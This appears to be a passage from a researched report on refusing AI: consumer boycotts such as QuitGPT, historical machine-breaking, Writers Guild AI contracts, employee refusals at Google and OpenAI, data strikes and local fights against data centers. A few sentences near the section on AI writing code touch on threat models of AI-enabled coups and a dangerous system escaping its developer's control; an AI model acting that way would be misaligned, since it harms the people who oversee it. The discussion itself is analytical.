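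*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) uses data from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower, which show what people did but not why. On Saturday, February 28, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. The number of Americans using the app fell 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday. Yet Lee found that daily US use was only 2% lower than a week earlier, and worldwide use rose 3% on Monday. Uninstalls are also a poor measure of lost revenue, since many people who delete the app never paid for it and those who did may still have a subscription.

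Claude's gains were more visible. Its US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and by 51% on Saturday, and on Monday they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. The boycott was only one cause. Fortune (2026) noted that Claude had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten of Apple's App Store after its Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. The Free Press Journal considered Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon a bigger cause of its subscriber growth than the advertisements. People who admired Anthropic's refusal may have signed up without having heard of QuitGPT. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* points out that ChatGPT was losing market share before the boycott. Claude's gains lasted, with card payments showing about 75% more paying US consumers by mid-May than in January.

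OpenAI kept growing too. Its annualized revenue passed $40 billion in August, about double its level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). Revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, but any loss was too small to stop the growth.

OpenAI's conduct is the clearest sign of influence. Within days of announcing the military deal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Pentagon to rework it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported new wording, agreed but not yet signed, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Unlike the earlier version, the new text also covered personal data that the government buys from brokers. Altman told employees that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

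Altman acted before cancellations could have cost OpenAI much money, so damage to the company's reputation is more likely why he did. QuitGPT contributed to that damage, but so did civil liberties critics and the contrast with Anthropic. Nobody can say whether he would have done the same without a boycott. The wording that Axios published partly met one of the campaign's demands, but it covered only surveillance, not autonomous weapons or political donations. In June, the campaign was still urging people to leave ChatGPT, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

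### Where the money goes

A boycott of one AI company can reduce that company's revenue much more than the industry's, because customers who leave may switch to a rival. Suppose a firm earns $25 billion a year, half of the industry's revenue, and a boycott costs it 4% of its own revenue, or $1 billion. If 80% of that money goes to a rival AI firm, the industry loses only $200 million, or 0.4% of its revenue.

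| Share of the quitters' money that moves to a rival | Boycotted firm | Rival | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1 billion | No change | −$1 billion |
| 80% | −$1 billion | +$0.8 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| All | −$1 billion | +$1 billion | No change |

Substitution is an advantage when a boycott aims to change one firm's conduct. The boycotted firm loses $1 billion while its competitor gains $800 million, which should worry its managers more than the loss alone. Substitution also makes it easier to recruit people, since they give up very little. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey of chatbot users, offers some support for this. It found that active users had used an average of 2.8 AI services in the past six months, and that 11 of the 14 people who had made Claude their main tool had come from ChatGPT. MediaPost doubts that most consumers know enough about AI to find an alternative,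 and it may be right about occasional chatbot users.

Boycotting one AI company does little to slow the whole field, mainly because customers switch to rivals, which can spend the extra income on more powerful models. Many people who left ChatGPT went to Anthropic, which had accepted a setback to keep limits on military use but is also one of the leading developers of advanced AI. Growth offsets much of the remaining effect. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $25 billion to $40 billion in under six months, and at that pace a company makes up a 4% loss in about two weeks.

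A boycott meant to slow the field would have to cover all the developers. In September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called for one in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026). He argues that the leading labs admit to building something dangerous without a plan for controlling it, and that government has failed to step in. He doesn't expect human extinction, but he fears catastrophes such as AI-made pathogens and attacks on infrastructure. Until companies have better answers, he wants them to stop building, or at least deploying, systems that nobody can trust. His demand bears far more directly on AI safety than QuitGPT's do, but he asks people to give up a tool many of them use every day, whereas QuitGPT asks them to switch brands.

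A campaign could combine QuitGPT's narrow target with demands about safety. *OpenAI Boycott Revisit* proposed something like this after several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. It cited broken promises of computing power for safety research and agreements that stopped former employees from criticizing the company. Each supporter would choose which reforms OpenAI had to make to win them back. Customers who switched to a rival that already met those conditions would be rewarding the safer company. That would not slow the field much, but it could make safety measures profitable. Outsiders would need to be able to check whether OpenAI had met the demands, and letting each supporter choose different ones would make it harder for the company to know what would end the boycott.

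### Why AI is hard to boycott

Many of the customers who matter most are businesses. In August OpenAI's finance chief told investors that the company now earned more from businesses than from consumers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*). An employee who objects to OpenAI usually can't cancel an employer's contract. Switching may also be difficult for the employer, because its staff have connected the AI to their own software and set up passwords and access rules for it. Businesses will still switch if the savings are large enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that by July closed models from the four leading US labs handled only 23% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. A campaign would have to make a supplier's reputation matter to businesses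 as much as its price.

Consumers can't easily avoid AI built into other products. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) observes that people can delete a chatbot, but that AI also runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. Some of this AI has little to do with advanced AI. Software that flags suspicious card payments, for instance, brings chatbot developers no revenue, so refusing it would put no pressure on them. Search matters more because Google puts AI answers at the top of its results and can pay for its models with advertising income. Someone who wants to withhold money from Google's AI therefore has to avoid much of what Google sells. Bundling also makes AI use look more voluntary than it is. The writer Anil Dash said that scathing criticism had "done zero to slow down adoption", but he accepted that default bundling accounted for much of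 that adoption (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A boycott by people who use a chatbot for free withholds little revenue from the developer, and can even save it money, because answering their questions takes computing power. Advertising is making these users a source of income that a boycott could reduce. Forlini reports that OpenAI had 100,000 advertisers signed up for ChatGPT by October.

The biggest obstacle to a boycott is that current sales don't pay for much of AI development. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). A boycott that removed 4% of that revenue would have cost it $520 million, or about 1.5% of what it spent. Investors who accept losses as large as OpenAI's are betting on what AI will earn later, and a boycott would have to change their minds about those earnings.

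Boycotts may find it easier to put financial pressure on OpenAI as it prepares to sell shares to the public. QuitGPT's organizers say they reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but nobody can observe such a loss because OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange. A publicly traded company has to publish its results every quarter, and investors can react the same day. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its employees to prioritize short-term revenue over adding users. That priority should make OpenAI more sensitive to cancellations by paying customers than it was in February.

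### Who could play the supermarkets' part

Makers of GM food reached almost all their European consumers through supermarkets, whereas AI developers mostly sell directly to users over the internet. The closest equivalents to supermarkets may be app stores and the cloud companies that rent out computing power, but Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build AI or sell products that contain it. They have much more to lose by dropping AI than a supermarket had by changing its soy supplier.

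Publishers and cultural platforms have been more willing to refuse. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) records that Bandcamp, a music site, banned AI-generated songs, Comic-Con banned AI art, Wikipedia banned AI-generated content, and the library service Hoopla agreed to remove low-quality AI books. These decisions apply to every seller or contributor, much as the supermarkets' decisions applied to every shopper. They could hurt a company that sells only a song generator, but they reject what AI produces rather than the companies that develop it, and developers of general-purpose models have many other uses to sell. A musician banned from uploading an AI song, for example, may still pay for a chatbot.

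Schools and universities can refuse a supplier. Bans on pupils' use of AI, like the one in Los Angeles, are mainly about learning and withhold little money. University contracts are worth more. According to the organizers, one QuitGPT supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over $1 million a year. It would take about a thousand contracts of that size to equal 4% of OpenAI's revenue in February. If many universities refused together, they would also damage the company's reputation among future customers and employees.

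Governments are the strongest candidates for an effective boycott, because they buy on a large scale and other buyers often copy their standards. The Contentious Politics of AI Network notes that the Swiss government has repeatedly declined to give contracts to Palantir, a data-analysis company. But governments can also use their buying power to oppose limits on AI. The Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to military use, and later did so.

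Public buyers would probably do more for AI safety by setting conditions than by refusing AI altogether. Supermarkets set conditions when they told suppliers what they would no longer accept and bought from those that could comply. A group of governments could buy only from developers that let outside experts test their most capable models and publish the results. Sales would then shift toward the developers that complied. The group would need to spend enough to make compliance worthwhile, and its members would have to keep to the conditions even when a developer that refused them offered a better or cheaper model.

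## Workers and creators who withhold labor and data

Skilled workers are usually harder to replace than customers, and they have tried for centuries to use that advantage against new machines, though their most famous attempt failed.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. People now use "Luddite" for anyone who hates technology, which is unfair to the original Luddites. They belonged to several trades with different grievances, as Randall recounts in *'Engines of Mischief'* (2006).

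The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire made stockings on frames that most of them rented. They were angry about falling pay and about "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from flat cloth, which women and apprentices could make on wider frames with little training. They did not object to the frames themselves. When Luddites broke into a stocking merchant's house in November 1811, they smashed all his wide frames and spared the standard ones. The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, faced a more direct threat from shearing frames that could do their whole job. In Lancashire and Cheshire, weavers attacked steam-powered looms.

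The state responded by deploying 12,000 troops, far more than Wellington had taken to fight in Spain and Portugal in 1808, according to Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952). In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that informers would stop talking if their evidence could get a man hanged, but the new law and extra soldiers did reduce unrest in the county. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

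The Luddites had plenty of discipline and public support. By early April 1812, most of Yorkshire's small cloth finishers had taken down their shearing frames or lost them to Luddite attacks. The large mills were harder to defeat. William Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds and stationed soldiers there every night, and on April 12 the defenders drove off a large Luddite force and fatally wounded two men. As long as mills like Cartwright's used machines, small finishers would have to bring theirs back or lose their trade. The Nottinghamshire knitters had a similar problem, because some hosiers agreed to pay better rates but nobody could make the others do the same. The House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate the trade. In 1816 Luddites wrecked more than 50 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough, and he moved the business to Devon.

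So the Luddites could stop the employers who were least committed to machines, but the work then went to those who were most committed.

### The Swing riots

Farm laborers had more success in 1830, when they rose up against threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, but one worker with a horse-powered machine could do the work of five. Laborers and craftsmen took part in more than 3,000 riots, arson attacks and other incidents across 45 counties in the name of Captain Swing, another invented leader. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

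Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They located machines through newspaper advertisements and farm surveys, then compared these locations with riot records from 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a known machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected machine purchases but had no other connection to riots, and chose soil. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil made no clear difference to unrest. Using only the differences in machine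 numbers that soil explains, they estimated that each additional machine led to about 6.5 more incidents. That figure probably overstates the effect of a single machine, since they could find only a small fraction of the machines in use, but it is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots. The link was about a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work.

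Soldiers put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The laborers soon lost the wage increases they had won. Yet Hobsbawm writes that threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". The abstract of a 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas. That claim deserves less weight because the published article, which deals with the causes of the riots, does not repeat it.

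Hobsbawm couldn't tell how much of the delay was due to the laborers and how much to their employers' doubts. Some farmers had left their machines out for the crowd to destroy. Many magistrates had advised farmers to stop using them, until the home secretary told the magistrates that machines deserved the same protection as other property. A farmer who threshed by hand probably also had less to fear from competitors than a cloth finisher did. AI developers are much more like Cartwright, but some of the businesses that buy AI may be more like the farmers, who were only half convinced that they wanted the machines.

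### When a strike gives leverage

Breaking machines was often a substitute for striking. In 1814 Nottingham's town clerk explained that knitters at one firm could stop work because they owned their looms, so the firm got nothing made without them. Knitters elsewhere couldn't, because most firms owned the looms and rented them out, which gave the firms control. Engineers at AI companies are in the renters' position, since the chips and trained models stay with the company when they leave.

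An employer usually gives in when it expects a stoppage to cost more than the workers' demand. Strikers have the most leverage when they are hard to replace, when stopping work costs the employer money immediately, and when their union covers so much of the trade that the work can't go elsewhere. Croppers were highly skilled and well organized but had no leverage over a mill owner who had replaced them with machines.

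Hobsbawm observes that employers mostly introduced machines in good years, when jobs were plentiful and few workers felt threatened. By the time a slump came, new workers were running the machines and the old workers could no longer stop production. So a union does best to bargain over a machine before it works well, as Hollywood's writers did with AI in 2023.

### The Writers Guild and the studios

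In its 2023 contract talks, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for most people who write American films and television series, proposed banning the use of AI to write or rewrite its members' material. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology, according to VICE's *The Hollywood writers strike is over and yes studios can use AI*. The writers went on strike on May 2.

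The writers had strong leverage because the Guild covered nearly the whole trade, so studios could not easily hire others. Late-night shows stopped immediately, though studios had enough finished scripts to keep some films and series going. Actors began their own strike in July and shut down most of what remained, so it is hard to know what the writers would have won alone. The writers and studios reached a tentative agreement on September 24, and 99% of voting Guild members approved it (Michigan Public, 2023).

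The agreement, set out in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not count AI as a writer. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated script, but it must disclose where the script came from and can't pay the writer the lower fee for a rewrite. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require them to. This is selective adoption in the form of a labor contract, and it protects refusers because a screenwriter who objects to chatbots can decline to use one without breaking the contract.

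These terms probably cost the studios little in 2023, when AI could not write a usable screenplay. They also could not make studios commission more work. Union-covered television writing jobs fell by 1,319 between 2023 and 2024, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood's Labor Talks*. TheWrap does not explain the drop, but it reports that studios have approved fewer films and series since the 2023 strikes.

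The loss of work weakened the writers' position in the next negotiation. By 2026 the Guild's health fund was running short, and the Guild's negotiators made it their priority. They reached a deal on April 4 after only three weeks. The studios promised the fund an estimated $280 million in new contributions and got a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one. Members approved the contract with 90.38% of the vote, according to WGA (2026).

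The 2026 contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023. The Guild's main new concern was that studios might license scripts to AI developers for training, and it won little on this. According to the WGA's summary, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial system must notify the Guild in writing, and the Guild can ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. It can't block the license or insist on payment. TheWrap reports that the studios cited the collapse of Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI as a sign that they had no real licensing business to bargain over. The A.V. Club concluded in *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* that licensing had become only "slightly more onerous".

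The contract's longer term may be the bigger concession, because it runs until May 2030 and AI is likely to change a great deal before the writers can bargain over it again with a credible threat to strike. They can press the studios in other ways until then. Written By, the Guild's magazine, reports that the Guild has met every major studio individually to discuss AI, as the 2023 contract provides.

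### Limits on use and limits on development

The writers' contracts limit how studios use AI, but not what AI developers build. OpenAI and Google were not parties to either contract as developers of AI, so the contracts leave them free to train more capable models even if studios follow every rule. The 2023 deal did not even stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned (Fortune, *Generative AI Hollywood screenwriters deal hints at future labor battles*, 2023).

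Limits on use can affect development indirectly by reducing what developers earn. But screenwriting is a tiny market for a general-purpose model. Unions would need similar terms in many large industries to give developers less reason to build, and even then most contracts would probably allow a good deal of AI use.

Limits on use may do more for AI safety by preserving human expertise. If nurses, judges' clerks and air traffic controllers could all insist that a person make certain decisions, institutions would keep people who know how to run them. That would help against gradual disempowerment, but not against a dangerous system that escapes its developer's control.

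To limit development directly, workers would have to refuse inside the companies that do it.

### Project Maven

The best-known refusal of this kind took place at Google in 2018. Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started the year before to pick out people and objects in drone footage using AI. When employees found out, they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, eventually signed the letter, and around a dozen people resigned.

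A much smaller group of nine engineers declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that separates sensitive data from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for classified contracts, but postponed it.

In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the next year. It also published AI principles and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It left open other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

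Other companies took over the work. Palantir became the main contractor for Maven's software, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on that contract to about $1.3 billion. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and a colleague argued in a post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. That December the Pentagon launched a chatbot service for its roughly three million staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

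The refusal therefore constrained Google for less than seven years and the Pentagon hardly at all. It was still an unusual success, because a small minority of employees, without a union, got one of the world's largest companies to give up a contract and a whole category of business. Google had good reason to agree, since the contract was worth very little compared with its other income and it didn't want to lose AI researchers, who were scarce. By 2024 its managers were less patient, and they fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

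### Refusals at AI developers since 2025

Military work still causes most of the open disputes. In 2025 about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London sought to join a union, partly because Google had dropped its weapons pledge. That September Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. Staff had protested for months, and Microsoft had fired several of them, but it acted after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The protesters probably made the story harder to ignore.

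In February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. They asked their own companies not to allow AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. If every developer refused, the Pentagon could not replace Anthropic with a more willing one. The effort failed within days, when OpenAI made its own deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, then resigned in protest. Sam Altman asked to rework the deal while he was also trying to calm his staff, so employees may have influenced the new wording as much as the boycott did.

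Few of these disputes were about how fast companies build AI. One exception came in November 2025, when more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter criticizing the company's "warp-speed" approach to AI development and warning of damage to democracy, jobs and the climate. Signing the letter did not involve withholding labor, so Amazon could carry on as before.

It is hard to say how often employees succeed. Chappidi and Singh did not separate staff resistance from other stakeholder feedback in their figures on abandoned systems. Employees who quietly decline a project or talk a manager out of it also leave no public record.

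AI researchers could have enormous leverage if they acted together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. The staff were hard to replace, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and their departure would have ruined the company almost at once. But they used this power to restore the person leading OpenAI's expansion, and many of them owned shares whose value depended on that expansion. Employees who want to slow development would be asking their colleagues to give up money, and a rival developer might gain from any delay.

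### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI developers, while engineers increasingly direct and review its work. This makes individual programmers easier to replace. If engineers refuse a task, their company can assign it to AI agents, and a strike would no longer immediately stop all coding. If nine engineers refused to build an air gap today, a tenth might finish it with an agent within a week.

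The people who remain essential may gain leverage for a while. Suppose a project once needed 100 engineers and now needs ten to set its direction and check the results. Those ten could stop it by walking out together, which is easier to organize than a walkout of 100. But the company also has fewer people to keep happy, so it can pay them extremely well and choose them for their loyalty.

If AI also takes over the directing and checking, employees will lose most of their power to refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this danger extends well beyond the workplace. Leaders have always needed many people to carry out their plans, and some of those people could refuse. A leader with a workforce of obedient AI systems would not need their cooperation. Developers can train AI to refuse certain orders, but the developers then decide which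 ones.

Staff who want lasting limits on advanced AI therefore have reason to seek those limits soon, while their companies still need them. Google's 2018 pledge lasted only until its managers changed their minds, so staff would do better to ask for commitments that don't depend on keeping their bargaining power, such as rights for outside inspectors or legal protection for whistleblowers.

### Withholding data

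People who don't work for an AI company may still supply it with data. In 2019 Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated what would happen if users withheld theirs. They removed the ratings of groups of users from a public collection of film ratings, retrained a recommendation system on the rest and measured how well it still predicted people's tastes. They called this kind of withholding a "data strike" and compared it with a boycott, in which users also left the service. They concluded that data strikes could be effective and add to the pressure of a boycott.

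Those simulations predate today's chatbots, and the result does not easily apply to language models. A film service depends on ratings from its own users, and a group with unusual tastes may be its only source of data about those tastes, but a language model developer can use text from almost anyone.

A rough calculation shows how little withholding data might increase a model's error. Researchers have found that this error falls predictably as the training data grows. Suppose the reducible error, the part that more data could remove, is proportional to *D*<sup>−0.1</sup>, where *D* is the amount of data. If people withhold 10% of the data, the reducible error is multiplied by 0.9<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 1.011, which is an increase of 1.1%. If they withhold half, it rises by about 7%. To raise it by 10%, they would have to withhold more than 60%.

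Estimates of the exponent vary between studies. Researchers at DeepMind put it at 0.28 for language models in 2022, which means that losing 10% of the data raises the reducible error by 3%. A developer can make up for a loss of that size with more computing power, better filtering or machine-generated text. The calculation assumes that losing any one page does as much harm as losing any other, and that the developer doesn't already have a copy of the withheld data.

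Existing copies of their work are a serious obstacle for data strikers. Deleting an essay doesn't remove it from a collection that a developer has already downloaded, whereas a worker who walks out stops producing that day. Sometimes contributors can't delete their own work at all. When Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, made a deal with OpenAI in 2024, some users removed or defaced their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended users.

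### Artists who take their work offline

Artists have gone further than most people in withdrawing their work. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, published in April 2026, draws on interviews from spring 2024 with 15 queer artists in the United States. Eight never used generative AI, and only one used it more than rarely. The researchers also invited people with positive views, but mostly skeptics volunteered, so the interviews are evidence of why artists refuse but not of how many do.

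One artist had stopped posting work online and shared it only "person to person". This artist didn't trust developers to honor an opt-out, and worried about photographs of old work on a forgotten blog. Another described fan fiction writers who begin the page with a request not to scrape their stories. She had used ChatGPT once, to explain a technical concept, and felt guilty about betraying other writers and artists.

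These artists hold each other to shared rules, at least loosely, so some of their circles are refusal communities. Fan artists already disapproved of tracing another artist's drawing without permission, and they extended that rule to AI. They also try to spot undisclosed AI images and call them out. As a result, artists now feel they have to prove that their own work is real.

Withdrawal hurts artists much more than developers. Most of the artists interviewed made art to share with others, often as gifts, and found friends and audiences through sites such as Reddit and Twitter. An artist who leaves loses those people, while the developer loses a few dozen images out of billions. Some artists stay online and corrupt their images to make them less useful for training. For most, though, withdrawing is a way to keep control of their work and stand by other artists, and it may be worth doing for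 those reasons even if no developer notices.

Courts can force developers to honor a refusal, which individual artists can't do. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. But the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, so a developer could buy the books and train on them anyway. In October 2026 the Writers Guild joined briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. If courts decide that training requires permission, creators could refuse together or demand payment, and the Guild's right to be told about licenses would become more valuable.

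### When data are scarce

Withholding data can matter far more when few people have it. Recent news, specialist discussions and well-kept reference sites are harder to replace than ordinary web pages, and their owners have begun to restrict access. *Consent in Crisis* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) found that within about a year, websites had fully restricted roughly 5% of the text in a large web collection that developers use for training, but more than a quarter of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The restrictions are mostly requests that a developer's software can ignore, and many of the owners wanted a better price.

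Even scarce data may have substitutes. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered hundreds of hours of recorded speech from its community to build its own language tools, and declined to sell the recordings to outside companies. OpenAI later trained a speech recognition model on data that included more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from the web. Te Hiku kept control of its recordings but could not keep the language out of OpenAI's model.

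Experts whom developers pay to write difficult problems and grade a model's answers are in a stronger position. They supply both labor and data, and developers don't already have copies of their future work. If most of the qualified people in a small field refused, they could slow a model's progress in that field, at least until the model could write and check such problems itself.

For AI safety, the most useful data to withhold may be the small amount that teaches a model something dangerous. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, so the model performed poorly on those viruses. But those genomes are public, and someone else can add them back. Scientists with unpublished results on how to make a virus more dangerous have more control, because if they all keep those results out of training data, a developer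 would have to repeat the experiments to replace them.

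## Communities that refuse land and power for data centers

Developers can keep copies of data that people later withhold, but every data center needs land and electricity, which can't be copied. It also has to be built in some community, where officials might reject it.

To train a leading model, a developer runs many thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly exchange results, so it is easiest to keep them in one building or a few neighboring ones. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 250-megawatt (MW) data center that Natelli Investments, a development firm, wanted to build in Wake County, North Carolina, with six buildings on about 190 acres. At full load, it would have used about as much electricity as 200,000 American homes. Few places have that much power to spare, and elsewhere a utility may need years to build new lines and substations.

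### Where residents can stop a project

Zoning is often residents' best chance to block a data center, because the local officials who decide it face those residents at the next election. Natelli needed officials to annex and rezone its land. After protests and petitions, it withdrew both applications. It blamed zoning rule changes that had delayed construction, so the protests may have been only part of the reason.

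Residents have less say over the grid connection, which a utility or grid operator approves, but they can lobby the politicians who oversee it. Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, reported that Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's main grid, and that the grid's operator delayed its review of them. The interconnection requests total an estimated 474 gigawatts (GW), or 474,000 MW, which is several times the most electricity Texas has ever used at once. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the order could delay about 300 large data centers but did not cover many others.

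A state or town can also refuse to subsidize a data center. This doesn't ban construction, but it may send a company elsewhere. Virginia has by far the most data centers of any state and exempts them from sales tax. In 2026 its Senate proposed a budget that would end the exemption, which had reached about $1.9 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026).

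Where the law allows it, residents can force a public vote. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved restrictions on data centers by roughly two to one. The restrictions apply to future projects (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). The city already had a data center project, which President Trump supported.

Both sides can go to court. Business groups sued one city for putting a data center referendum on the ballot, and the judge let the vote go ahead but warned that a court could invalidate the result (Route Fifty, *Data centers hit the ballot this year*, 2026). Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, a community of 3,000 people, voted to reject a project backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and got a settlement that let them build (Schneier and Sanders, *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*,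 2026). A small town can rarely pay for a long case against companies of that size.

Some local officials want the data centers. Port Washington's mayor, Ted Neitzke, told a radio station that he worried more about having no development at all, and what that would mean for the city's roads and high school. In Coweta, Oklahoma, the city manager expected the schools to gain most from the planned data centers. A developer refused by one town is most likely to turn next to a town that is short of money.

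### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power used most of these methods decades earlier, and in Austria they stopped a finished plant. On November 5, 1978, the government held a referendum on whether to start the Zwentendorf reactor, northwest of Vienna. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which probably led some of his political opponents to vote no regardless of their views on nuclear power. The no side won with 50.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and the ban still holds.

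This constraint has lasted, but it applies only to Austria. Utilities built a coal plant near Zwentendorf to replace the lost electricity. In 2000, the Czech Republic started its Temelín reactors near the Austrian border despite Austrian protests. Austria still imports some nuclear power from its neighbors.

Nuclear power declined in the United States without any single deciding vote. AI Impacts attributes much of the decline to safety regulation, which it traces largely to public outcry. It estimates that this regulation made plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, the cost per kilowatt fell by a constant fraction each time total nuclear capacity doubled. Opposition and regulation then slowed construction, which slowed the fall in costs. Comparisons between countries also suggest that politics mattered. France built dozens of reactors while Italy banned them, although both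 could have bought the same technology.

But slower growth in demand explains part of the American decline. Before the oil crisis of 1973, electricity use had grown by about 7% a year. Afterwards it grew less than half as fast, and utilities had more plants on order than they needed. Interest rates also rose, which hurt nuclear plants badly because owners spend most of the money before they can sell any power. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973 and placed their last orders of the century in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, so neither it nor the protests that followed could have started the decline.

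The Shoreham plant on Long Island is a clearer case of local refusal. In 1983, Suffolk County decided that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in the emergency planning that federal regulators required. The owner had spent about $6 billion by 1989, when it agreed to close the plant before commercial service began. Suffolk had leverage because the owner needed its cooperation and couldn't turn to another county instead.

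Data center opponents have a harder task than Suffolk did. American utilities were losing interest in reactors by the mid-1970s, but AI companies want more computing power than they can get. A data center can also train a model or serve users from a thousand miles away, so its owner has more sites to choose from.

### Counting blocked and delayed projects

The most widely quoted figures on this opposition come from Data Center Watch, which sells detailed reports on the subject and is part of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. In the same three months, the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, spread across 49 states.

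The next quarter was quieter, with 45 affected projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). But the number of groups hardly changed, and the affected projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

A blocked project is a far bigger loss to a developer than a delayed one, which may open a few months late. The tracker's first report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years, so only 28% of the value was blocked. The public summary for early 2026 combines the two. If the same share applied to the $130 billion, opponents would have blocked about $37 billion of projects, but the share may well have changed.

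A second tracker, Relae, counts only cancellations that it attributes to community pushback. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, and valued them at $64 billion (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally denied seven of the projects and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

| Tracker and period | Projects | Value | What the value covers |
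|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, first report (two years) | – | $64 billion | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed |
| Data Center Watch, January–March 2026 | 75 or more | About $130 billion | Blocked and delayed together |
| Data Center Watch, April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked and delayed together |
| Relae, July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |

The dollar values are less reliable than the project counts. Data Center Watch's summary does not explain how it values a project. Trackers usually rely on what developers announce, and an announcement may include buildings and chips that the developer would add over many years or not at all. The average project is worth about $1.7 billion in Data Center Watch's first-quarter figures and $4 billion in Relae's, so adding the two trackers' totals together would be misleading.

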